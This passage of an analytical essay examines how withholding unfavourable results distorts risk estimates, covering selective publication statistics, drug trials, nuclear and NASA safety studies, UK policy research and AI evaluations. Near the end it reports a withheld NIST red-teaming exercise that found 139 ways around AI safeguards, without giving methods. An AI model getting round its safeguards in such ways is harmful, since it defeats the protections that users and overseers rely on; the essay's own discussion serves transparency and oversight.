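In the example of the risk scores, suppose that only 60% of developers have measured theirs, and readers know this percentage but not which developers have done so. Unravelling then stops at a score of about 61. Developers with lower scores publish them, those with higher scores withhold them, and readers assume a score of 61 for every developer that hasn't published. That figure is the average across developers without a study, who average 50, and those hiding a result, who average about 81. A developer with a score of 80 therefore looks 19 points safer by withholding it, while developers that never ran a study look about 11 points more dangerous than they are on average.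 If 90% of developers had measured their scores, unravelling would continue to about 76.

A simpler example shows how a reader should revise an estimate of a model's risk when the company publishes no result. In it, 500 companies have high-risk models and 500 have low-risk ones. Each company has a 60% chance of having studied its model. A study gives a bad result 80% of the time if the risk is high and 20% if it is low. Companies publish good results and withhold bad ones.

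- Of the 500 high-risk companies, 200 have no study, 240 have a bad result that they withhold, and 60 publish a good result. That makes 440 silent companies.
- Of the 500 low-risk companies, 200 have no study, 60 have a bad result that they withhold, and 240 publish a good result. That makes 260 silent companies.

Of the 700 silent companies, 440, or about 63%, are high-risk. A reader who initially thought a company had a 50% chance of being high-risk should therefore raise that to 63% on learning only that it has published nothing. If the reader knew that every company had run a study, 400 high-risk and 100 low-risk companies would be silent, and the reader should move to 80%. Public registration of studies before their results are known can allow this stronger inference.

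A reader who makes this adjustment is right on average. He gives each of the 700 silent companies a 63% chance of being high-risk and each of the 300 that published a 20% chance, which adds up to the correct total of 500 high-risk companies. He still can't tell which 300 of the 700 are hiding a bad result. A reader who ignores silence leaves the 700 at 50% but lowers the other 300 to 20%, so withholding biases his average estimate down to 41% when the truth is 50%.

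Silence is weaker evidence of high risk when companies also have innocent reasons for it. Suppose they also fail to publish half of their good results, because of trade secrets or lack of time. Then 470 high-risk and 380 low-risk companies are silent, and the reader's estimate of the probability that a silent company is high-risk should rise only from 50% to 55%. Silence is therefore more concerning from a company that usually publishes its good results than from one that rarely publishes anything. Economists have also modelled the cost of disclosure as a reason for silence, an idea that Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, credits to a 1983 paper by Verrecchia and discusses alongside uncertainty about whether the information exists.

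### Estimating the missing results

Readers can sometimes correct a published estimate rather than just distrust it, particularly if they know the sponsor's rule for withholding results. Suppose a company withholds every drug trial with an estimated effect below 1.96 standard errors and publishes one at 2.2. One sensible correction is to find the true effect at which a published result would be equally likely to fall above or below 2.2. That effect is about −0.5, so the trial gives hardly any reason to think that the drug works. The same correction lowers a published result of 3 only to 2.7. When the cut-off is known, a result just above it therefore deserves much more suspicion than one well above it.

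The rule is usually unknown, so statisticians have to estimate it from the published studies. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, do this with a selection model. They assume that the published studies come from a larger set, in which a study with result *x* has probability *p*(*x*) of being published. If a result of 2 is ten times as likely to be published as a result of 1, then results of 2 will be over-represented in print by a factor of ten relative to results of 1. Someone who knows these relative chances can correct for the distortion. Andrews and Kasy give two methods for estimating them without seeing the unpublished studies.

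One method uses replications, in which researchers repeat published experiments on new people. Suppose the original and the repeat are equally precise. Without selection, pairs with a significant original and an insignificant repeat would be as likely as the reverse. Now suppose 60 pairs go from significant to insignificant and only two go the other way. Because the repeats are published whatever their results, the imbalance must come from the choice of which originals to publish, and significant results must have been about 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Andrews and Kasy's actual estimates of this ratio for experimental economics and psychology were above 30.

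The other method needs only the published studies, as long as some are more precise than others. If small and large studies measure similar effects, the small studies' results should differ only in having more random scatter. Gaps in the scatter show which results are missing. In research on the minimum wage, Andrews and Kasy estimated that studies finding a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies finding no significant effect. In research on treating children for worms, they estimated that insignificant results were more likely to be included, but the estimate was so uncertain that there may have been no selection at all.

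Both methods show only the relative chances of publication. Multiplying all the chances by the same number leaves the mix of published results unchanged, as with the company that published 50% of its favourable results and 5% of the others. A statistician may therefore be able to correct the average effect without knowing whether ten studies are missing or a thousand. A count of the unpublished studies would help to settle that, even if their results stayed hidden.

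The corrections also rely on assumptions that may fail. If researchers plan well by running small studies where they expect large effects, the second method will wrongly indicate selective publication. Neither method can do much about a study that was weak by design, such as an AI evaluation with poor elicitation.

Perhaps the greatest obstacle to using these methods in AI is that they need many comparable studies, while a reader may have just one report on one model, from the company that made it. The reader can still ask how much hidden selection would overturn the finding. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, applied this approach to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed sets of questions. They looked at 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead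 was too small to be statistically significant even if the provider had tested only one model.

Hidden selection could matter more for the other three. In Yang and Chen's simplest calculation, the top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would remain significant even if its maker had chosen it from as many as 13 to 17 private variants, depending on how similar the variants were. The third-ranked model's lead of 1.81 standard errors would no longer be significant with three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant even with an assumed 27 variants.

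Similar variants tend to have correlated scores, so they need a smaller statistical allowance than the same number of independent ones. Yang and Chen estimate that 27 related variants need the same allowance as somewhere between 5 and 19 independent ones. Outsiders can't measure the correlation without access to the models, and even someone with access can easily measure the wrong one. In one family that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but 0.46 on the score that would decide the ranking. They suggest that the people who run rankings ask each company how many candidates it tried and when it fixed the list, although a company's own count would not prove that it had kept to that list.

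## Contracts, unpublished trials and the measured effect in medicine

In medicine, researchers can identify unpublished trials without relying on a company's own count. Ethics committees approve trials before they begin, and regulators review many of them afterwards, so both hold files on trials that were never published in a journal. The ethics committees' files also record some of what sponsors and researchers agreed about publication.

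### What the contracts allow

In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) read the protocols, or plans submitted for ethical approval, of 647 randomized trials in which a company had some involvement. Six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003. An agreement about publication was mentioned in 456 of them, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company the right to review a manuscript or to reject it. Only 39 left the researchers free to publish, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that weren't in the files.

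The 86% covers both vetoes and rights to comment on a draft, which are much weaker. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately, but the wording of the agreements was too ambiguous for them to do so. They cite a smaller Danish study in which companies could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

Readers of the published articles rarely learned about these rights. Of the trials whose protocols gave the company a right to review or reject, 240 led to a journal article. Of these articles, 177 (74%) didn't mention the agreement, 45 disclosed it, and 18 implied that the authors had been free to publish. Companies could also influence the text more directly, since two-thirds of all the published articles had a company employee among the authors.

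Some restrictions on publication are reasonable. In a trial that runs in many hospitals, one hospital could cause confusion by publishing the results for its own patients early, and a patent application may justify a short delay, but neither concern justifies a permanent veto.

Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask the researchers whether companies had used their rights under the agreements, so the study can't show how much the agreements affected publication. About 61% of the trials with a restrictive agreement were published in a journal, compared with 72% of those without restrictions. But only 39 trials had no restrictions, and most of those were led by academics rather than companies, so the gap may have nothing to do with the contracts.

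### Betty Dong's thyroid study

In May 1988, Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), signed a contract that let the maker of Synthroid veto publication of her study of the drug. *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial by Drummond Rennie (1997) in the medical journal JAMA, describes the case. Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, the hormone that people with an underactive thyroid lack. It had most of the American market, and its maker told doctors that rival products were not equivalent. In 1986, Dong had published a letter that reported wide variation in hormone content between products and favored two brands, one of them Synthroid. The company approached her the next year to compare Synthroid with three competitors, and both sides expected Synthroid to prove better.

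The company paid $250,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). Dong's team gave 22 women each of the four products for at least six weeks, in random order, and measured thyroid hormones in their blood. By the end of 1990 it was clear that the four products were equivalent by the regulator's general criteria. The team estimated that switching from Synthroid to the alternatives might save $356 million a year.

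The company, which changed owners and names during the dispute, spent the next four years arguing that the study was too flawed to publish. It challenged the choice of patients, whether they had taken their pills, the reliability of the blood tests, how the study was run and the statistics, and it alleged unspecified ethical problems. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. The company's staff had inspected the work about three times a year and had agreed to the statistical methods in advance.

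In a more substantial objection, the company argued that each result should be corrected for the patient's baseline hormone level, because patients with an underactive thyroid may still make a little of the hormone themselves. With that correction, the products no longer looked equivalent. The 1996 *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, answers that treatment essentially turns off the patient's own production, so there is little left to correct for. The correction also gave some patients negative amounts of hormone, which is impossible. Most of the differences between the products in the company's analysis came from another measure, thyrotropin, which indicates how well the treatment is working. Rennie concedes that individual patients' thyrotropin differed even though the averages were similar, which might matter to a patient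 who switches brands.

JAMA accepted Dong's paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. The company could veto publication, because under the contract the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent". Dong had told the journal that the company opposed the paper but hadn't mentioned the veto, because university lawyers had assured her that such clauses had never stopped a publication. In January a new university lawyer told her that UCSF would not defend the authors if the company sued, and she withdrew the paper. The company was up for sale, and the chemical firm BASF bought it in March for $1.4 billion. That summer, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data, without crediting her team, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor.

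The Wall Street Journal exposed the affair in April 1996. The company's president told the newspaper, "I stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the company had marketed Synthroid misleadingly, and noted that the company had never disclosed Dong's results. The company gave up its veto that month, and JAMA published the paper in April 1997. Public Citizen estimated that the delay cost patients $258 million, based on wholesale prices and only up to 1996. The Los Angeles Times put the cost at more than $2 billion.

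It is hard to believe that the company would have fought for years to block the same study if the results had favored Synthroid, so this looks like suppression rather than discretion. Rennie makes the same argument, though he was hardly neutral, since he was an editor at JAMA and a member of UCSF's staff. The company's president may have sincerely thought the study was flawed, but most studies have flaws, and a sponsor that dislikes a result has a strong reason to look for them.

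Rennie calls the case extreme. He cites a survey of about 2,100 life scientists in which nearly 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of those, 28% (about 5% of everyone surveyed) said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey could not show whether the sponsors or the scientists had wanted the delay.

### The regulator's record and the journals' record

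To measure how far withheld trials distort the evidence on a class of drugs, researchers need a list that includes those trials. The FDA has such a list for drugs it has reviewed. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support an application, state the main outcome and method of analysis in advance, and then submit the results.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The files covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged each trial positive, negative or questionable based on its main outcome.

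| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published articles (48 of 51) presented them as positive. Nearly all of the 31% of trials that were not published were unfavourable. Eleven other unfavourable trials were published as positive. Their main outcome had shown no significant benefit, so their authors led with another result that did. Nine of those articles left out the original main outcome.

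The drugs' average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published estimate was 32% too high. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The effect is the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and patients on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Some of the inflation came from missing trials and some from how authors wrote up the others. The average effect is 0.37 in the FDA's figures for the published trials alone, so roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap came from leaving trials out and the other 0.04 from what the articles reported. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports effects for fluoxetine (Prozac) and a slow-release form of paroxetine that are about a tenth smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals,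 even though neither drug had unpublished trials.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all of its FDA trials. They couldn't tell whether the gaps arose because companies and researchers never submitted the papers or because journals rejected them. They excluded articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished even though those articles had reported their results.

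A follow-up suggests that the problem has shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged half of the trials positive, and all 15 of those were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with a conclusion that matched the FDA's, up from 11% for the older drugs. Six were unpublished, and five of those were trials of one drug, vilazodone.

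The remaining two trials, both of desvenlafaxine, show how unfavourable results can be published as a favourable one. Neither trial had found a significant benefit. The published article pooled them and used a different method from the one planned to handle patients who dropped out, and the pooled result was significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the effect was 0.10 and not significant.

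The newer drugs had an average effect of 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, an inflation of about 21%, compared with 32% for the older drugs. The two newest drugs had almost no inflation. The gap also disappeared when the analysis included only doses the FDA had clearly approved, but this is weaker evidence of honest reporting than it seems, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials. With only four drugs, one company's habits can change the result a great deal, and the newer record would look much better without vilazodone's five missing trials.

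### Comparing industry with other sponsors

Companies sponsored all of these trials, so the FDA's files can't show whether other sponsors would have produced a more accurate record. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, updated its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. For the update, Lisa Bero and four co-authors gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

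The ratio of 1.27 given earlier comes from this review. It compares how often industry-sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on whether the product worked, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low in quality. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than in other studies, so someone who reads only the conclusions may get a more favourable picture than the data support.

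Poor research methods don't seem to explain the difference. Cochrane's reviewers found that industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients to treatments, following them up completely and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. The sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. But these checks assess each published study separately, so a company could run four careful trials, publish only the one with the most favorable result, and still receive the top rating for it.

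The reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. That claim is stronger than the comparison can support, because companies may choose better drugs or weaker rivals. Trials of the same drug against the same rival, run by people with different interests, would help separate these explanations.

### The same two drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found many such cases among antidepressants and antipsychotics. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor did better in one of three trials of the same two drugs with other funding.

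Three trials are too few to prove anything, so Oostrom combined the evidence from many pairs of drugs:

1. The data came from 509 published trials, all randomized and double-blind. Each trial had two or more groups of patients, and each group received one drug or a placebo.
2. Oostrom counted a group as sponsored if the maker or seller of its drug had funded the trial or had certain other links to it, such as an employee among the authors.
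3. Within each trial, Oostrom measured how much better the drug did than the placebo or, if there was none, the least effective drug.
4. Oostrom then compared that advantage between sponsored and unsponsored tests of the same drug in the same pair. When its maker was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved, against 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. Otherwise the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for that pair is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points.
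5. Finally, Oostrom put the antidepressant and antipsychotic scores on a common scale and averaged across pairs with a regression, which also allowed for the year of publication and the type of score.

The average sponsorship effect was 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of a drug over its comparison (0.35). The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. Giving more weight to trials with more patients reduces the estimate to 0.10. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial.

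The effect was clear for antidepressants, but for antipsychotics it was smaller (0.09) and not statistically significant. This fits the pooled comparison of newer antipsychotics described earlier, where accounting for sponsorship made little difference.

Oostrom then asked how the effect arises. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and their patients were about equally ill. Adjusting for such features left the effect at 0.16. These design features accounted for an estimated 4% of the effect, but the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. The data also omitted some choices, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

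The evidence for selective publication was better. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. Other researchers had obtained many of these results from regulators and companies. If a sponsored drug did one standard deviation better, its trial was about 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For unsponsored drugs the difference was 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

How much of the sponsorship effect this explains depends on how many trials are still hidden:

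- Adding the 77 known unpublished trials to the published ones reduces the effect by 20%.
- If each of those 77 stands for four similar trials, the reduction is about 50%.
- If the true number of trials is four times the whole sample, and all the missing ones resemble the 77, the reduction is about 90%.

The factor of four comes from a public registry. Researchers registered 163 suitable antidepressant trials there between 2006 and 2010, and only 23% of them had results in Oostrom's data. Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the sponsorship effect. That may be right, but only the 20% figure comes from trials whose results anyone has seen.

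From 2005, leading medical journals required preregistration, the public recording of a trial before patients are enrolled. The sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 among trials published up to then to about 0.07 among later ones, a statistically significant drop. Preregistered trials showed no sponsorship effect on average, compared with 0.19 for the rest, though this difference was less certain because only about one trial in eight was preregistered. Norms and reporting laws were changing in the same years, so preregistration may not explain the whole fall.

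The fall in the sponsorship effect after 2005 makes the 90% figure harder to accept. According to the registry, most trials registered in 2006–2010 were missing from the data, yet the effect in those years was small. If companies had still been hiding mainly unfavourable trials, the effect should have been larger. Perhaps more of the later trials went unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. In that case, the earlier hidden trials may have been fewer than Oostrom's factor of four implies, or more heavily selected.

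### Fields without a regulator's files

All of these estimates depend on records that people outside the companies could obtain. Without those records, the gap in the antidepressant literature might have gone unnoticed. A common check for missing studies, similar to Andrews and Kasy's comparison of small and large studies, is to plot the results and see whether small trials report larger benefits. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied this check to the published trials of the same 12 drugs and found no visible sign of a problem, although nearly a third of the trials were missing.

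AI evaluation has no equivalent of the FDA's files. No outsider has a list of every test a developer ran on a model, with the main measure fixed in advance, so nobody can calculate an AI equivalent of the gap between 94% in the journals and 51% in the FDA's files. Oostrom's method would also be hard to use. Paroxetine is the same molecule whoever tests it, but developers update their models every few months, and two groups of testers rarely use the same tasks and put the same effort into elicitation.

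The bias could be larger or smaller for AI evaluations than for drug trials. A drug company that withheld a trial from the journals could mislead doctors, but the FDA still saw the result. An AI developer that withholds a test might keep it from everyone, which would make withholding more useful and harder to detect. But drug companies use favourable articles in their marketing, and a reassuring safety test may do less for an AI company's sales. It is also easier to predict which result a drug company wants than which result an AI developer wants.

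The medical figures are mostly about whether treatments work, while AI risk reports are about harm. Cochrane's reviewers found only four papers that compared findings on harms by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favourable findings on harms, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so they could be anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely.

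## Public agencies that withhold estimates of a technology's dangers

Public agencies, like drug companies, can withhold results, and they have more reason to if they both promote a technology and estimate its dangers. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did both. It helped to build a commercial nuclear industry and also licensed its reactors, until Congress dissolved it and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975.

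### The reactor study that got worse

In the 1950s, private insurers would cover a nuclear plant for only $60 million of damage, too little for the companies that wanted to build one. Congress considered adding government cover and asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC passed the question to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which nine universities ran under contract to the agency. Brookhaven's 1957 study, WASH-740, put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Experts guessed that the yearly chance of a major accident at any one reactor was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Congress added $500 million of government cover.

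The cover was available only to reactors licensed before August 1967. According to an NRC history of the period, a congressman casually asked at a 1964 hearing whether the AEC would update the study before seeking an extension, and James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, said yes. Brookhaven took on the work, and a committee of AEC officials under Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, supervised it. At their first meeting, the officials agreed that the report should be as objective as possible and should avoid both "over-pessimism", which might turn the public against nuclear energy, and the appearance of a whitewash. Some expected milder results than in 1957 because engineers had learned a great deal since.

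The update's results were worse than those of the 1957 study, mostly because reactors had grown. The 1957 study had assumed a plant producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, while the update assumed 1,000 megawatts, and a larger plant has more radioactive material to release. Brookhaven's scientists also declined to assume that safety systems would work, and they did not estimate probabilities because they lacked the data. They defined the worst case as the most severe accident that nobody could show to be impossible. One calculation gave 45,000 deaths, and an accident could have spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania. By December 1964 the scientists expected the worst-case damage to be 40 to 100 times what the 1957 study had found.

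Officials in the reactor development division of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) objected that opponents of nuclear power, including the coal lobby, would quote the worst case and ignore any statement about how unlikely it was. One of them suggested studying "reasonable accidents" instead. The officials were partly right, since readers can learn little about the risk from a worst case without a probability. But the AEC also needed a frightening result. If the scientists had assumed that the containment building would hold, the estimated damage outside the plant would have been so small that Congress might have asked why the industry needed government insurance. The AEC therefore wanted a high estimate for the insurance law and a low one for the public.

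Beck proposed to satisfy both needs with two reports. The first, a summary of 15 to 20 pages, would tell Congress that the consequences were worse than in 1957, without giving numbers. The second, a technical report published some months later, would give the numbers without mentioning insurance. Beck denied wanting to hide anything, because both reports would be public. In January 1965 Brookhaven drafted the summary, which stated that there was no reason to expect less damage than in WASH-740, and that the damage could "conceivably" be "substantially greater". Neither statement was false, but a reader would hardly guess from them that the scientists had a factor of 40 to 100 in mind.

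Beck also hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which Brookhaven wouldn't do. From 1,500 reactor-years of operation without a catastrophe, the firm was 95% certain that the chance of one was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year. The limit was that high mainly because there was so little operating experience. If the true chance had been one in 500, the reactors would still have had about a 5% chance of running that long without a catastrophe. Showing by this method that the chance was below one in a million would take about three million reactor-years. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

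At first the AEC published none of the update. Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes that the agency refused requests for it from antinuclear groups and then from Senator Mike Gravel, though it promised Gravel a new study. The agency released the update in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

### The Rasmussen report

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the new study, which became WASH-1400. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probability of an accident with *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a failure back to the broken pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. If cooling fails only when two pumps both break, and each breaks independently one time in 100, the chance of failure is one in 10,000. A fire that disables both pumps one time in 1,000 raises that chance to about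 11 in 10,000, so the result depends heavily on whether the analysts have thought of the fire.

The AEC's general manager thought the study would "bury WASH-740", according to one staff member's notebook. Ramey, who remembered the failed update, didn't want Rasmussen to study consequences before showing that the probabilities were low. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he told colleagues. He gave way in May 1973, when the old update was about to come out anyway. By then Rasmussen had offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects, so the AEC had a favourable forecast of the result before it fully committed itself.

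The draft reactor safety study that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) released in 1974 found, as expected, that the consequences of a meltdown would usually be small. But it put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, roughly 60 times the expected figure. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The AEC had chosen the researcher, shaped the question and hoped for good news, but the study it paid for contradicted its beliefs.

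The AEC had more influence over how the study was presented. Ramey had added a section comparing nuclear accidents with everyday risks, and Wellock traces the executive summary back to it. The version the NRC published in 1975 stated that fires, dam failures, air crashes and earthquakes with similar consequences were all much more likely than reactor accidents, and that earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the consequences. It compared the frequency of air crashes, which are common enough to count, with that of meltdowns, which Rasmussen's team had to calculate from diagrams.

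Strong criticism of the study led the NRC to appoint an outside review group in 1977, headed by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. They also found, as the NRC announced, that the executive summary had lent itself to misuse and that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms.

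An error margin that is too narrow can make a danger look smaller even when the central estimate is right. The number of accidents to expect depends on the average of the possible values, which rises as the uncertainty widens because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that the true chance of a meltdown lies between a tenth of their middle estimate and ten times it. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 2.7 times the middle estimate. If the range should have been a factor of 100 in each direction, the average is about 50 times the middle estimate.

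The electricity industry's own reviewers also thought the error range was too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* set Lewis's findings beside those of EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund. It concluded that Rasmussen's average risk was probably 12 times too high and his error range too narrow by a factor of 13. The industry had an interest in showing that the risk was lower, but not obviously in showing that the estimate was less certain.

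The NRC accepted Lewis's findings in January 1979 and told its staff to use such methods cautiously. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small leak and operator errors. The NRC notes that Rasmussen's study had identified both as significant causes of a meltdown, and the accident restored the study's reputation.

### The Apollo estimate

The AEC had estimates that a lawsuit could force it to release, but NASA reportedly stopped making numerical risk estimates after receiving an unwelcome one. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) reports that an analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", and that NASA's administrator felt "the numbers could do irreparable harm".

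The evidence for this story is thinner than for the AEC's. Jones works at NASA's Ames Research Center but was writing about half a century after the episode, and Jones's summary of it names neither the administrator nor the study. *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, also from Ames, gives much the same account and calls the results "unacceptably pessimistic", but it may not be independent. NASA probably did abandon the method, but the exact percentage and the administrator's words are less certain.

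The estimate was probably far too low for the missions that flew. Astronauts landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least six landings would be about one in ten million. But NASA worked intensely on safety after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, so the estimate may have been more reasonable for the earlier design.

Even a wrong estimate can be useful if it makes engineers look for weak points. Jones argues that NASA designed the Space Shuttle without an estimate of the risk and so accepted dangers it didn't need to, such as having no escape system for the crew. Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, managers put the chance of an accident at one in 100,000. Analysts afterwards put it at about one in 100. It is unclear whether an estimate would have changed the design, since NASA was also trying to cut costs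 and carry more. But managers could hardly have believed the chance was one in 100,000 if a proper analysis had put it at one in 100 from the start. NASA later adopted a policy of using quantitative as well as qualitative risk assessment.

### How common the problem is

The reactor and Apollo cases are well known partly because they are extreme. The best attempt to find out how often a government holds back research is *Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016), a British inquiry that the charity Sense about Science asked a retired appeal judge to conduct. It examined the research that departments commission from outsiders to guide policy. The inquiry asked 24 departments and two agencies for lists of the studies they had carried out or commissioned. Only four departments and the two agencies supplied full lists. Ten departments replied that finding the information would cost too much. The Ministry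 of Defence's research laboratory estimated that the search could take 160 working days.

Nobody could therefore calculate what share of the research had gone unpublished. Sedley fell back on cases that had mostly reached the press, and found no recent evidence that the government had suppressed a study indefinitely. He did find good evidence of delay, some of it political:

- A review of food banks contradicted a minister who had denied that benefit changes were driving people to use them. Its authors said the government held it for eight months. Officials blamed peer review, but the authors said the first reviews had been positive.
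- An analysis of immigration found less effect on British workers' jobs than the home secretary had claimed. The Home Office released it two days after the BBC alleged that the prime minister's office was blocking it.
- A paper on how shale gas extraction might affect the rural economy appeared after someone had requested the information twice under environmental law.

In an older case, the home secretary declined to publish a 2007 study whose researchers opposed raising the minimum age for marriage visas, saying that the first draft was flawed. The researchers revised the study and published it themselves. The government raised the age anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the change because there was no good evidence that it would prevent forced marriages. The flaws may have been real, as they may have been in Betty Dong's thyroid study, but Sedley argued that a government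 with doubts about a study should publish both the study and the doubts.

Sedley thought most outside research probably appeared without undue delay. Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, reads the findings as evidence of disorganization more than of deliberate suppression. That seems fair, but disorganization also makes suppression easier. If a department doesn't know what it has commissioned, an official can hold a report back for months without anyone asking for it. Some studies disappear when the only official who knew about them changes jobs, and Sedley calls these "ghost research".

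Jonathan Portes, an economist who gave evidence to the inquiry, argued that the harder it is for ministers to delay or redraft research, the less reason they have to commission independent research at all, which is the same problem as with Apollo. Sedley replied that the departments with registers of their research were among those that did the most research, though departments that do a lot of research may have more need of a register. He proposed a central public register. A year later, according to Hansard, a government spokesman told the House of Lords that departments could already publish their research on the government's website, but that doesn't help anyone find out which research is missing from it.

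### Federal AI testing

The US Department of Commerce contains both the body that promotes AI and the body that tests it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In October 2024, NIST and the AI safety company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise in Virginia, where about 40 researchers looked for weaknesses in several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the finished report. The public learned of it in August 2025 from a Wired story, which The Decoder summarizes in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

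People familiar with the report told Wired that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the new administration's hostility to diversity programmes was the reason, and another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

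All of these explanations come from unnamed people or guesswork, and more than one may be true. In July 2025 the administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing, which suggests that the administration didn't object to finding weaknesses in AI systems. The plan also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from the risk framework that the exercise had used, so the administration may have objected to the framework instead. NIST also had a reason of its own to be reluctant, because participants had found some of the framework's categories too vague to use. If officials did hold the report back before the new administration took office, they could have done so without being ordered to, by guessing what their next superiors would want.

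NIST also houses the main federal centre for testing AI models. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* quotes his promise that it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI, which gave it something like the AEC's double role. The centre did publish unfavourable results at first, and GovConExec describes its report on weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But an agency meant to help American companies had little reason to hide the weaknesses of a Chinese competitor.

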